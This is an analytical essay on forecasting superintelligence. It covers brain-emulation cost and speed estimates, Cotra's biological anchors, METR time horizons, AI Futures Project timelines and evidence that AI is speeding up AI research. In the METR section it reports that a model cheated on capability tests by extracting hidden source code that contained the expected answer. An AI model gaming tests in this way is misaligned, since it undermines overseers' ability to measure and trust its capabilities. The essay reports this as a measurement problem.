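The first working brain emulation would add one mind to a world of eight billion people. It would think about as well as the person whose brain it copied, or somewhat worse if the model had flaws. Its owners could try to get more intellectual work from it by running it faster, running many copies or altering it. Running it faster or copying it depends mainly on computers, while altering it depends mainly on neuroscience. The lag between the first emulation and superintelligence therefore depends partly on whether computing or neuroscience had been delaying emulation.

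### How many emulations a million dollars runs

Sandberg's 2014 model includes a measure called overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day the first one works. He chose that price because an emulation costing about $1 million would start to compete economically with a human. A large overshoot means that many copies could start work at once, or that fewer emulations could run much faster if programmers can divide a brain model among enough processors.

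When hardware is the last part to arrive, the project starts its emulation as soon as its whole computing budget can buy a big enough machine. With budgets of $1 million to $1 billion, $1 million then pays for between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one, so overshoot can't exceed one.

When neuroscience arrives last, computers keep getting cheaper while the project waits:

Overshoot = ($1 million / project budget) × 10^(years of waiting / years for a tenfold gain)

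Suppose $30 million could buy enough computing for one emulation in 2055, but the neuroscience isn't ready until 2065. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 5.6 years, $1 million would run about two emulations on the first day. If the neuroscience took until 2100, $1 million would run 3.6 million. Both numbers would be ten thousand times higher if emulating a brain needed 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^22.

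Half of the model's outcomes have an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter reaches several billion and the top tenth reaches 10^16. Sandberg wasn't sure how plausible these extremes were. They look impossible given the electricity they would require. Running 10^16 emulations would use roughly 10,000 times as much electricity as the world now uses, even with chips at the efficiency ceiling assumed in GATE and the coarsest brain model that has a processing figure in the roadmap (10^15 FLOP/s).

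### What one emulation would cost to run

In 2026 one author made a rough estimate of the cost of running an emulation, relying heavily on an AI model for the calculations. By this estimate, a single emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

Memory determines the number of chips. The estimate starts from the detailed brain model of Zanichelli and colleagues and adds synapses that can learn. Updating each synapse only when a signal arrives, and using 16-bit numbers, reduces the computing requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, which about 5,000 chips could provide. But the machine must also store every synapse, which takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 44,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The lower end of the cost range assumes that engineers can delete many of the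 weakest synapses without spoiling the emulation. Nobody has shown this for a realistic brain model, so the top of the range has the best support.

Buying the hardware leads to a similar conclusion. At 2026 prices, enough of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to hold 3.5 petabytes would cost about $880 million. If the scan and the neuroscience were ready today, overshoot would be about 0.001, the lowest possible value in Sandberg's hardware-limited cases.

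A thousandfold fall in cost would raise that overshoot to about one. It would also reduce a running cost of $40,000 an hour to $40. How long this takes depends on which trend continues:

| Rate of hardware progress | Years for a thousandfold fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months (Bostrom's faster rate, 1998) | 10 |
| Doubling every 18 months (Bostrom's slower rate, 1998) | 15 |
| Computing per dollar, 49% a year (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 17 |
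| GPU memory per dollar, 9% a year (Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025) | 80 |

The last row matches the bottleneck in the 2026 estimate, but it is probably too pessimistic, because a designer could buy cheaper memory separately.

Nobody can build an emulation in 2026, so these are not forecasts of what the first one will cost. If it arrives in 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model, hardware will have had 38 more years to improve. At Epoch AI's rate, an hour of emulation that would cost $40,000 on today's hardware would then cost about a cent, although physical limits would probably stop the decline before it got that far. At the memory rate, it would still cost about $1,500, far more than most human experts charge.

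### Why more chips don't buy much speed

In 1998 Bostrom expected a few doublings of processor speed to turn a human-level AI into a weak superintelligence, which would think faster than a person but be no smarter. Single-processor speed has since stalled, and adding processors in parallel does less to speed up one emulated brain.

A detailed brain model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. A neuron's next state depends on signals from neurons on other chips, so every processor has to finish a step and exchange results before any of them can start the next. The machine has to complete each step within 100 microseconds to run in real time, or within 100/N microseconds to run N times faster.

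In the 2026 estimate, 20,000 chips hold about 4.3 million neurons each, and a chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its neurons. At five times real time, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for communication. At ten times real time, each step would have to fit into 10 microseconds, which is less than the update alone takes. The estimated limit for an early emulation is therefore about five times real time.

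Adding chips shortens the calculation but not the communication. If exchanging signals really takes those 9 microseconds, ten times as many chips, at ten times the cost, would cut the calculation to 1.1 microseconds but only double the speed, from five times real time to about ten. Even an unlimited number of chips would reach only about eleven times real time. At a hundred times real time, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single round trip across the network.

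The limit may be less strict than this. Signals in a real brain can take several milliseconds to travel between distant regions, so chips simulating those regions might not have to exchange data at every step. Purpose-built hardware with faster connections would also help.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, is far more optimistic about speed. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed, and takes a thousand times as typical. He is describing a mature industry, not the first machine. But at a thousand times real time, light travels only 30 metres in the time available for one step, so the computer would have to be much more compact than today's data centers. At a million times, light would travel only 3 centimetres, and it is hard to see how a machine whose parts must all stay synchronized could run that fast.

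If cost does rise in proportion to speed, running an emulation faster produces thought sooner but not more cheaply. The early machine is an exception because it needs its chips for their memory even at real time, so running it five times faster would cut the cost of an hour's thought from $40,000 to about $8,000.

### What a group of copies could do

Once a brain has been scanned, running another copy of the emulation takes only another computer. The Colossus 2 data center has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, so it could run 75 emulations at 20,000 chips each. The 2026 estimate uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of that year. Together, these could run about 2,000 emulations, which is fewer than the number of people who work at many universities.

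Copies could still be more productive than the same number of ordinary people. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposed saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the owner would start a copy from that moment and delete it afterwards, so every worker would be fresh. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for jobs lasting under an hour.

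Shulman expected more from experiments on education. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, delete all but the best performers, and start the next round from those, so that gains would accumulate. This works only if the copies accept deletion, and he argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

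This would be too expensive at first. At $40,000 an hour, running 1,000 copies for a year would cost $350 billion. If the price fell a thousandfold, it would cost $350 million, which a large company could afford. An emulation with fixed synapses could perform the short tasks but couldn't benefit from the education, so the second method may also have to wait until researchers understand the brain's learning rules.

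Adding more emulations also brings diminishing returns. In some of the fields where economists have measured it, progress has grown roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. If this applied to emulations, a hundred times as many would do research only ten times as fast. Work that depends on physical experiments would gain even less, because faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as cell growth.

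### Altering the emulated mind

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) doubted that emulation alone would lead beyond human intelligence. He distinguished methods that engineers can easily extend from those they can't. If a learning algorithm produces a machine as intelligent as a person, a better algorithm should produce a more intelligent one. Emulation is harder to extend because, past a certain point, a better emulation is only a more accurate copy. He concluded that going further would require some other method as well, although emulated researchers on fast hardware or in large clusters might find that method sooner than people would.

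One possibility is to modify the emulation. Bostrom suggested in 2005 that changing its architecture might create a "strong superintelligence", one both faster and better than a human mind. Such changes are easier to try in software than by surgery, because an experimenter can restore the earlier version after a failure. Shulman proposed imitating the effects of drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes. He warned that most such alterations would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the search would need a large number of copies and would raise ethical objections.

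Hanson expects much less from altering emulations. He assumes that people will still understand brains poorly when emulation arrives, and that only a limited set of tweaks will be useful. Poor understanding is plausible, because an engineer can copy a brain accurately without knowing why its wiring works. But researchers may understand the brain well enough to improve it soon after emulation if neuroscience was the last of the required technologies to arrive, rather than if they succeeded by copying everything in fine detail.

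Even a successful first improvement might not lead to superintelligence. Chalmers suggested a demanding standard for it, a mind as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument that machines would reach this standard assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough to reach a hundred times the starting level, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale. But he also considered diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Nobody has altered a brain in this way, so it is not known which pattern the improvements would follow.

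### Whether speed and numbers are enough

If alteration fails, fast copies might still count as superintelligent. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion guide, gives Bostrom's later definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Performance can reasonably include speed. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and reach an answer before any human expert of similar ability.

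A group of emulations could add breadth by including a leading expert in each field. Bostrom does not count the scientific community as a superintelligence because nobody can converse with it in real time. That objection would not apply to a group of emulations running a thousand times faster than people, because they could debate a question for 50 minutes during a three-second pause and then give a single answer. At five times human speed, they would have 15 seconds, which is hardly enough time to confer.

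The objection is that none of these minds is smarter than its original. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a gain in one doesn't count as a gain in the other. If a person could never understand an idea, however long they thought about it, a faster copy couldn't either, and a million copies would share the same blind spots. Experts from different fields could correct one another, but each would be no better than the best human in their field.

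Bostrom's original definition, "much smarter than the best human brains", fits the second answer better. His later definition allows the first, provided that the emulations run hundreds or thousands of times faster than people. A few thousand copies running at five times human speed would meet neither.

### How long the lag could be

The shortest lag the arguments support is months or less. It requires that neuroscience or scanning arrive long after the hardware, that computers be able to run a brain hundreds of times faster than real time, and that the definition of superintelligence count speed. The owner would then only have to start the copies.

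If hardware is the last of the required technologies to arrive, the first emulation could cost as much as $1 billion. Making emulations cheap enough to copy widely would take about 10 to 17 years if their cost fell at the rates seen for computing power, or up to 80 years if memory remained the bottleneck. Hanson expects an economy of cheap emulations to double every few weeks and that era to last only a year or two, though he bases the duration on a pattern from just three earlier eras (foraging, farming and industry). He doesn't claim that superintelligence would necessarily follow.

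Making an emulated mind better as well as faster requires altering it or finding another method. Chalmers thought it reasonable to expect AI smarter than any human "within years" of human-level AI, and superintelligence "within years" of that. His cautious figure for each step was "within decades". The lag between the first emulation and superintelligence could be from a few years to more than half a century, allowing for both steps and for a first emulation that is too expensive to experiment on. If alteration fails and the emulated researchers find no other method, the lag has no upper limit.

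## Forecasts built on the progress of AI itself

Most forecasts of superintelligence now start from AI systems that already exist. These forecasts don't require scanning a brain, and forecasters can compare them with new models every few months. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the most influential early example, still used a number from neuroscience.

### The brain as a yardstick for training AI

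Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the method. Cotra took an estimate of the brain's computing power (Carlsmith's work was partly for this purpose) and worked out how much computing it would take to train a neural network of similar power with the methods of 2020. She then compared that requirement with what developers could buy each year, allowing for better algorithms:

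Effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

FLOP here means the total number of operations over a whole training run. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

The brain's computing power doesn't determine how much training a network needs, so Cotra estimated the training separately, using several "anchors". The human lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. The neural network anchors extrapolate from the training that smaller networks have needed, and their estimates depend on whether a task takes seconds or years. The genome anchor assumes the network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome could store. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have ever performed,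 nearly all of it in nematode worms.

She weighted the anchors by plausibility, and the combined forecast had a median of 2053. In 2022 she revised the median to about 2040. All the inputs were explicit, and past computing prices and spending had been measured, but the anchors were educated guesses about a machine nobody had built.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that forecasts of this kind never work. He wrote the essay partly as an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed, which he estimated at 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed early, and by 2004 Japan's Earth Simulator was four times as fast, but strong AI didn't arrive with them.

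According to Yudkowsky, the date superintelligence arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge would need. A forecaster can plot the first on a graph but has almost no information about the third, and the predicted date is unreliable if even one of the three is unknown.

He also argued that the brain's computing power is a poor guide to what a machine needs. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does as quickly as recognising a face can involve only about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this with billions of cells working in parallel, whereas a chip can perform a billion steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but the reverse isn't generally possible, so some tasks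 that take a brain an enormous number of operations should need little computation on a chip. By his estimate, the brain also uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation, so evolution probably didn't find the most efficient design.

This is a strong argument against using the brain as an estimate of what AI requires, but it doesn't show how much less a better design would require or when anyone would find one. It supports treating the brain as a rough upper bound for a skilled designer, which isn't enough to determine a median.

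Alexander's 2026 retrospective defends much of Cotra's method. Developers improved AI mainly by building larger data centers, as she expected, and no new paradigm has replaced the one she extrapolated. The strangest anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. A version that keeps only the brain anchor with tasks lasting hours to days gives nearly the same date. Alexander admits that this may have been luck. The training requirement remains untested because nobody has built the machine it describes. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than Cotra did, reasoning that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better first. The evidence so far favours the first possibility.

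### The input that went wrong

The retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's inputs, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data and projections. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing but badly wrong about algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
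| Computing used in training (forecast implied by the other two rows) | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. With steady growth of 3.6 times a year from 2020, closing the gap takes 22 years, until 2042. With growth of 10.7 times a year, it takes 12 years, until 2032. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress gives 2033, and correcting everything else but that gives 2038. The median in Davidson's full model also moves earlier, from 2043 to 2030, when Crox enters Epoch's numbers.

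Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower growth because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on general intelligence. Later work suggested assuming faster growth instead, since algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an easy task where little room for improvement remains.

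She had warned that she had researched this input least, but the warning did not widen the forecast's range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that the model used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computing, when a range for each would have shown how much the date depended on them. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Alexander has a stake in this history because he helped write AI 2027, a scenario with much earlier dates.

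### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled human would need, so a system with a 12-hour horizon might take only minutes to do a job that takes a programmer 12 hours.

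No single test was easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes two of them. One has 66 single-step software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. The other, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR puts all the tasks on one scale by timing human experts on them.

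Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures, as Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains. One way to write such a curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^b)

The chance of success is 50% when the task is as long as the horizon, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be three hours.

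Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's 50% horizons as four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). On a logarithmic scale, the points lie near a line, but the line gets steeper around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The estimated doubling time therefore depends on the start date the forecaster chooses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives the three doubling times in the table below.

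A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings from 12 hours to a month is:

log2(167 / 12) = 3.8

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

These dates assume that the 12-hour figure is right, but its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The date would be June 2026 with the fastest doubling time and the upper end of the interval, and October 2028 with the slowest doubling time and the lower end. So the starting point adds as much uncertainty as the growth rate.

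The interval is wide because the test was running out of hard tasks. To find the level of difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both easier and harder than that level. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the set, a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot, and there are no harder tasks to limit it from above. This is why METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

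Cheating also makes a model's horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to exploit the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same software, so a single horizon figure would mostly reflect how METR chose to score cheating.

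### What the horizon leaves out

METR itself listed several ways in which its original tasks differed from real work. A program could score all the answers automatically, no other people or AI agents were involved, resources were rarely limited, and mistakes seldom had consequences. Witkin also criticised the sample of people whose times were used to measure task length as small and unrepresentative. If these people were slower than typical professionals, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would change little if the error was similar for short and long tasks.

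A model has different horizons for different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon would be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted a horizon of hours or days for the same kind of task.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were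 also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a program can check, so progress on those problems may not carry over to choosing a research direction. The time horizon is the best-measured input in this literature, but nobody has measured how a given horizon relates to superintelligence.

### From time horizons to an automated coder

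The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to make that connection in stages. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The scenario's timeline model extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate when an AI could replace the best programmers.

In 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of that model. A central target was its "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

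4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On such a curve, the data have little effect on the forecast date. A model with an eight-hour horizon would reach a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) in 23 months, and a model with a one-minute horizon would reach it in 33 months. On an ordinary exponential with four-month doublings, the weaker model would be three years behind instead of ten months.

There is a reasonable argument for the curve. An AI that could do every human job, however long, would have no finite horizon, so the horizon must eventually rise faster than any exponential. This doesn't establish when that faster growth begins or how quickly the horizon then rises. FutureSearch, which co-wrote the AI 2027 timeline forecast, recalled six months later that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected (FutureSearch, 2025).

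The authors replaced the model in December 2025 and have since conceded much of the point about the curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list two "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from horizons: nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about the superexponential curve in ways that produce vastly different dates. Lifland also said that the old model's output was December 2028, but that he had put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown errors. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

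The new model defines an Automated Coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update added two ways of estimating the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The authors prefer the uplift method, a simple version of which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

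Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log2(19) × 5 months = 21 months

That gives May 2028, but the current uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated 4 in an internal survey, while a METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time, starting at 4 gives September 2027 and starting at 1.2 gives May 2029.

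Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI Futures Project uses all three in the same model of how fast AI improves, and the same people chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception that they disclosed, but they acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices.

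The group is clearer than most about what would change its mind, because it compares AI 2027 with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates don't account for slower growth in computing and staff.

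### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

These forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. In 2026 outsiders got their first detailed look at whether this is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

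The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

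The estimate depends on which models and which period the analyst includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump with otherwise unchanged progress, and that the acceleration became clear only with the unreleased ones. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the rate before October 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the change.

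The 80% figure is much less well supported than the 1.9 figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster.

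In informal polls, employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and framing. Faster coding also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. In response to METR researcher Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, one reader said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

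OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, which is much less than double. The report also says that OpenAI's staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

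OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports how often agents succeed at real research work. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam considers such data the best evidence against the early dates. An agent that completes fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks falls far short of the time horizons of 12 hours or more that METR's tests suggest. He calculates that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

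His point about the level is convincing, because real research is messier than METR's tests. The slow growth is harder to interpret because staff decide which tasks to give an agent, and OpenAI warns that they may have changed the mix as models improved. If they now assign harder tasks of the same nominal length, the success rate will understate the improvement. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would show how much of the difference comes from changes in the mix.

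### The 2027 dates and the step after them

Within a week of METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

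They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about what METR's figures imply if 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, and the median date for the superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

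The February date deserves less weight than the simpler estimates. It comes from discarding futures that don't match the evidence, which is sound if the model is basically right. But the model gave the actual result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model, and the authors couldn't determine why it had failed. All of these estimates rely heavily on a year of data from one company, on staff reports, or on both.

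Others who take early dates seriously read the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She also asked for much more and better concrete evidence.

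The step from automated research to superintelligence is the least measured part of these forecasts. The AI Futures model assumes that after coding, AI will take over "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Lifland set the model's rate of improvement in AI's taste at 2.3, Brendan Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3. Preliminary tests by P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on problems with checkable answers, but the useless evaluation designs in METR's November tests suggest that AI falls short of experts on open-ended work.

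The authors also add their own judgement to the model when they estimate the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Halstead capped this time at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. In a randomly chosen quarter of the simulated futures, he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. No measurement supports these numbers, because nobody has yet automated AI research.

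The date is very sensitive to how long each generation of AI takes to build the next. If automated researchers took six months to build their first successor, and each later generation took 70% as long as the one before, ten generations would take about 19 months. At 95%, they would take four years, and if each generation took 10% longer than the one before because the remaining problems were harder, they would take eight. A company could begin to measure this ratio once its AI had designed two successors without human help, but by then the transition would already be under way.

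## What the brain emulation baseline adds

Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI needs before superintelligence follows, so forecasts based on AI's progress have no clear endpoint. Forecasts of brain emulation have a clearer one because the human brain already exists. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for tracking emulation in drafts of a 2012 book chapter on how AI might lead to superintelligence.

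They argued that evolution has already produced the software for human intelligence, so engineers could copy it from a brain instead of inventing it. Emulation relies mostly on scaling up existing microscopes and brain simulations, which they thought might make it largely an engineering problem and therefore more predictable than AI designed from scratch.

The brain's existence proves that a physical object can have human-level intelligence. It doesn't prove that a much smarter mind is possible, or that a digital computer can reproduce a brain, which Sandberg had to assume in his model.

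The engineering claim holds for some parts of the work. Muehlhauser and Salamon quoted the 2008 roadmap's view that emulation would probably require modestly better microscopes, more automation of scanning and image processing, ordinary progress in computers and modelling, and a research push to infer what neurons and synapses do. Engineers have since made good progress on microscopes and automation. But the research push is still missing in at least one crucial area, since almost nobody works on the rules by which synapses change.

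### Whether a copy needs understanding

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article arguing that the technological singularity is not near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045, the year Kurzweil had predicted for the singularity.

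Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. A computer chip has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and experience have refined each circuit in a brain separately. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on Arnold Kling's blog. They also thought progress in neuroscience was too irregular to extrapolate. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they compared it to fusion and cancer research, where major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

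In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. His most substantial objection was that the genome is too small to specify every circuit separately, so it must build the brain by reusing a limited number of patterns. The genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to 750 megabytes for the whole body, far too little to specify trillions of synapses individually.

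This is a good answer to the claim that evolution shaped every circuit individually. It is weaker against the complexity brake, because short instructions can build something that is very hard to understand, and knowing that the instructions are short doesn't reveal what they are. Experience also adds detail that the genome doesn't contain.

Others replied that emulation needs no such understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had already argued that even with a good scan, modellers need to know how the brain's parts behave, and that little of that knowledge existed.

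Earlier that year, Robin Hanson had taken a position between these two. *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011), a post on Timothy B. Lee's blog, quotes his argument that a modeller only has to learn which signals matter in each part of the brain and how that part turns inputs into outputs. Hanson's example was the artificial ear, which 200,000 people were using although nobody had fully simulated the physics of a real ear.

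Hanson's standard is sensible because it requires more than a scan but much less than a theory of intelligence. His example makes the standard look easier to meet than it is. Engineers can play a sound to an ear and measure the response, while neurons deep in the brain receive signals from thousands of other cells. An artificial ear also does the job of an ear without copying any particular one. The evidence from animals is divided. Simple, nearly identical model neurons were enough to predict the responses of many of a fly's feeding and grooming circuits, which supports Hanson. Research on the worm supports Allen and Greaves, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years and still don't know enough about how its neurons behave.

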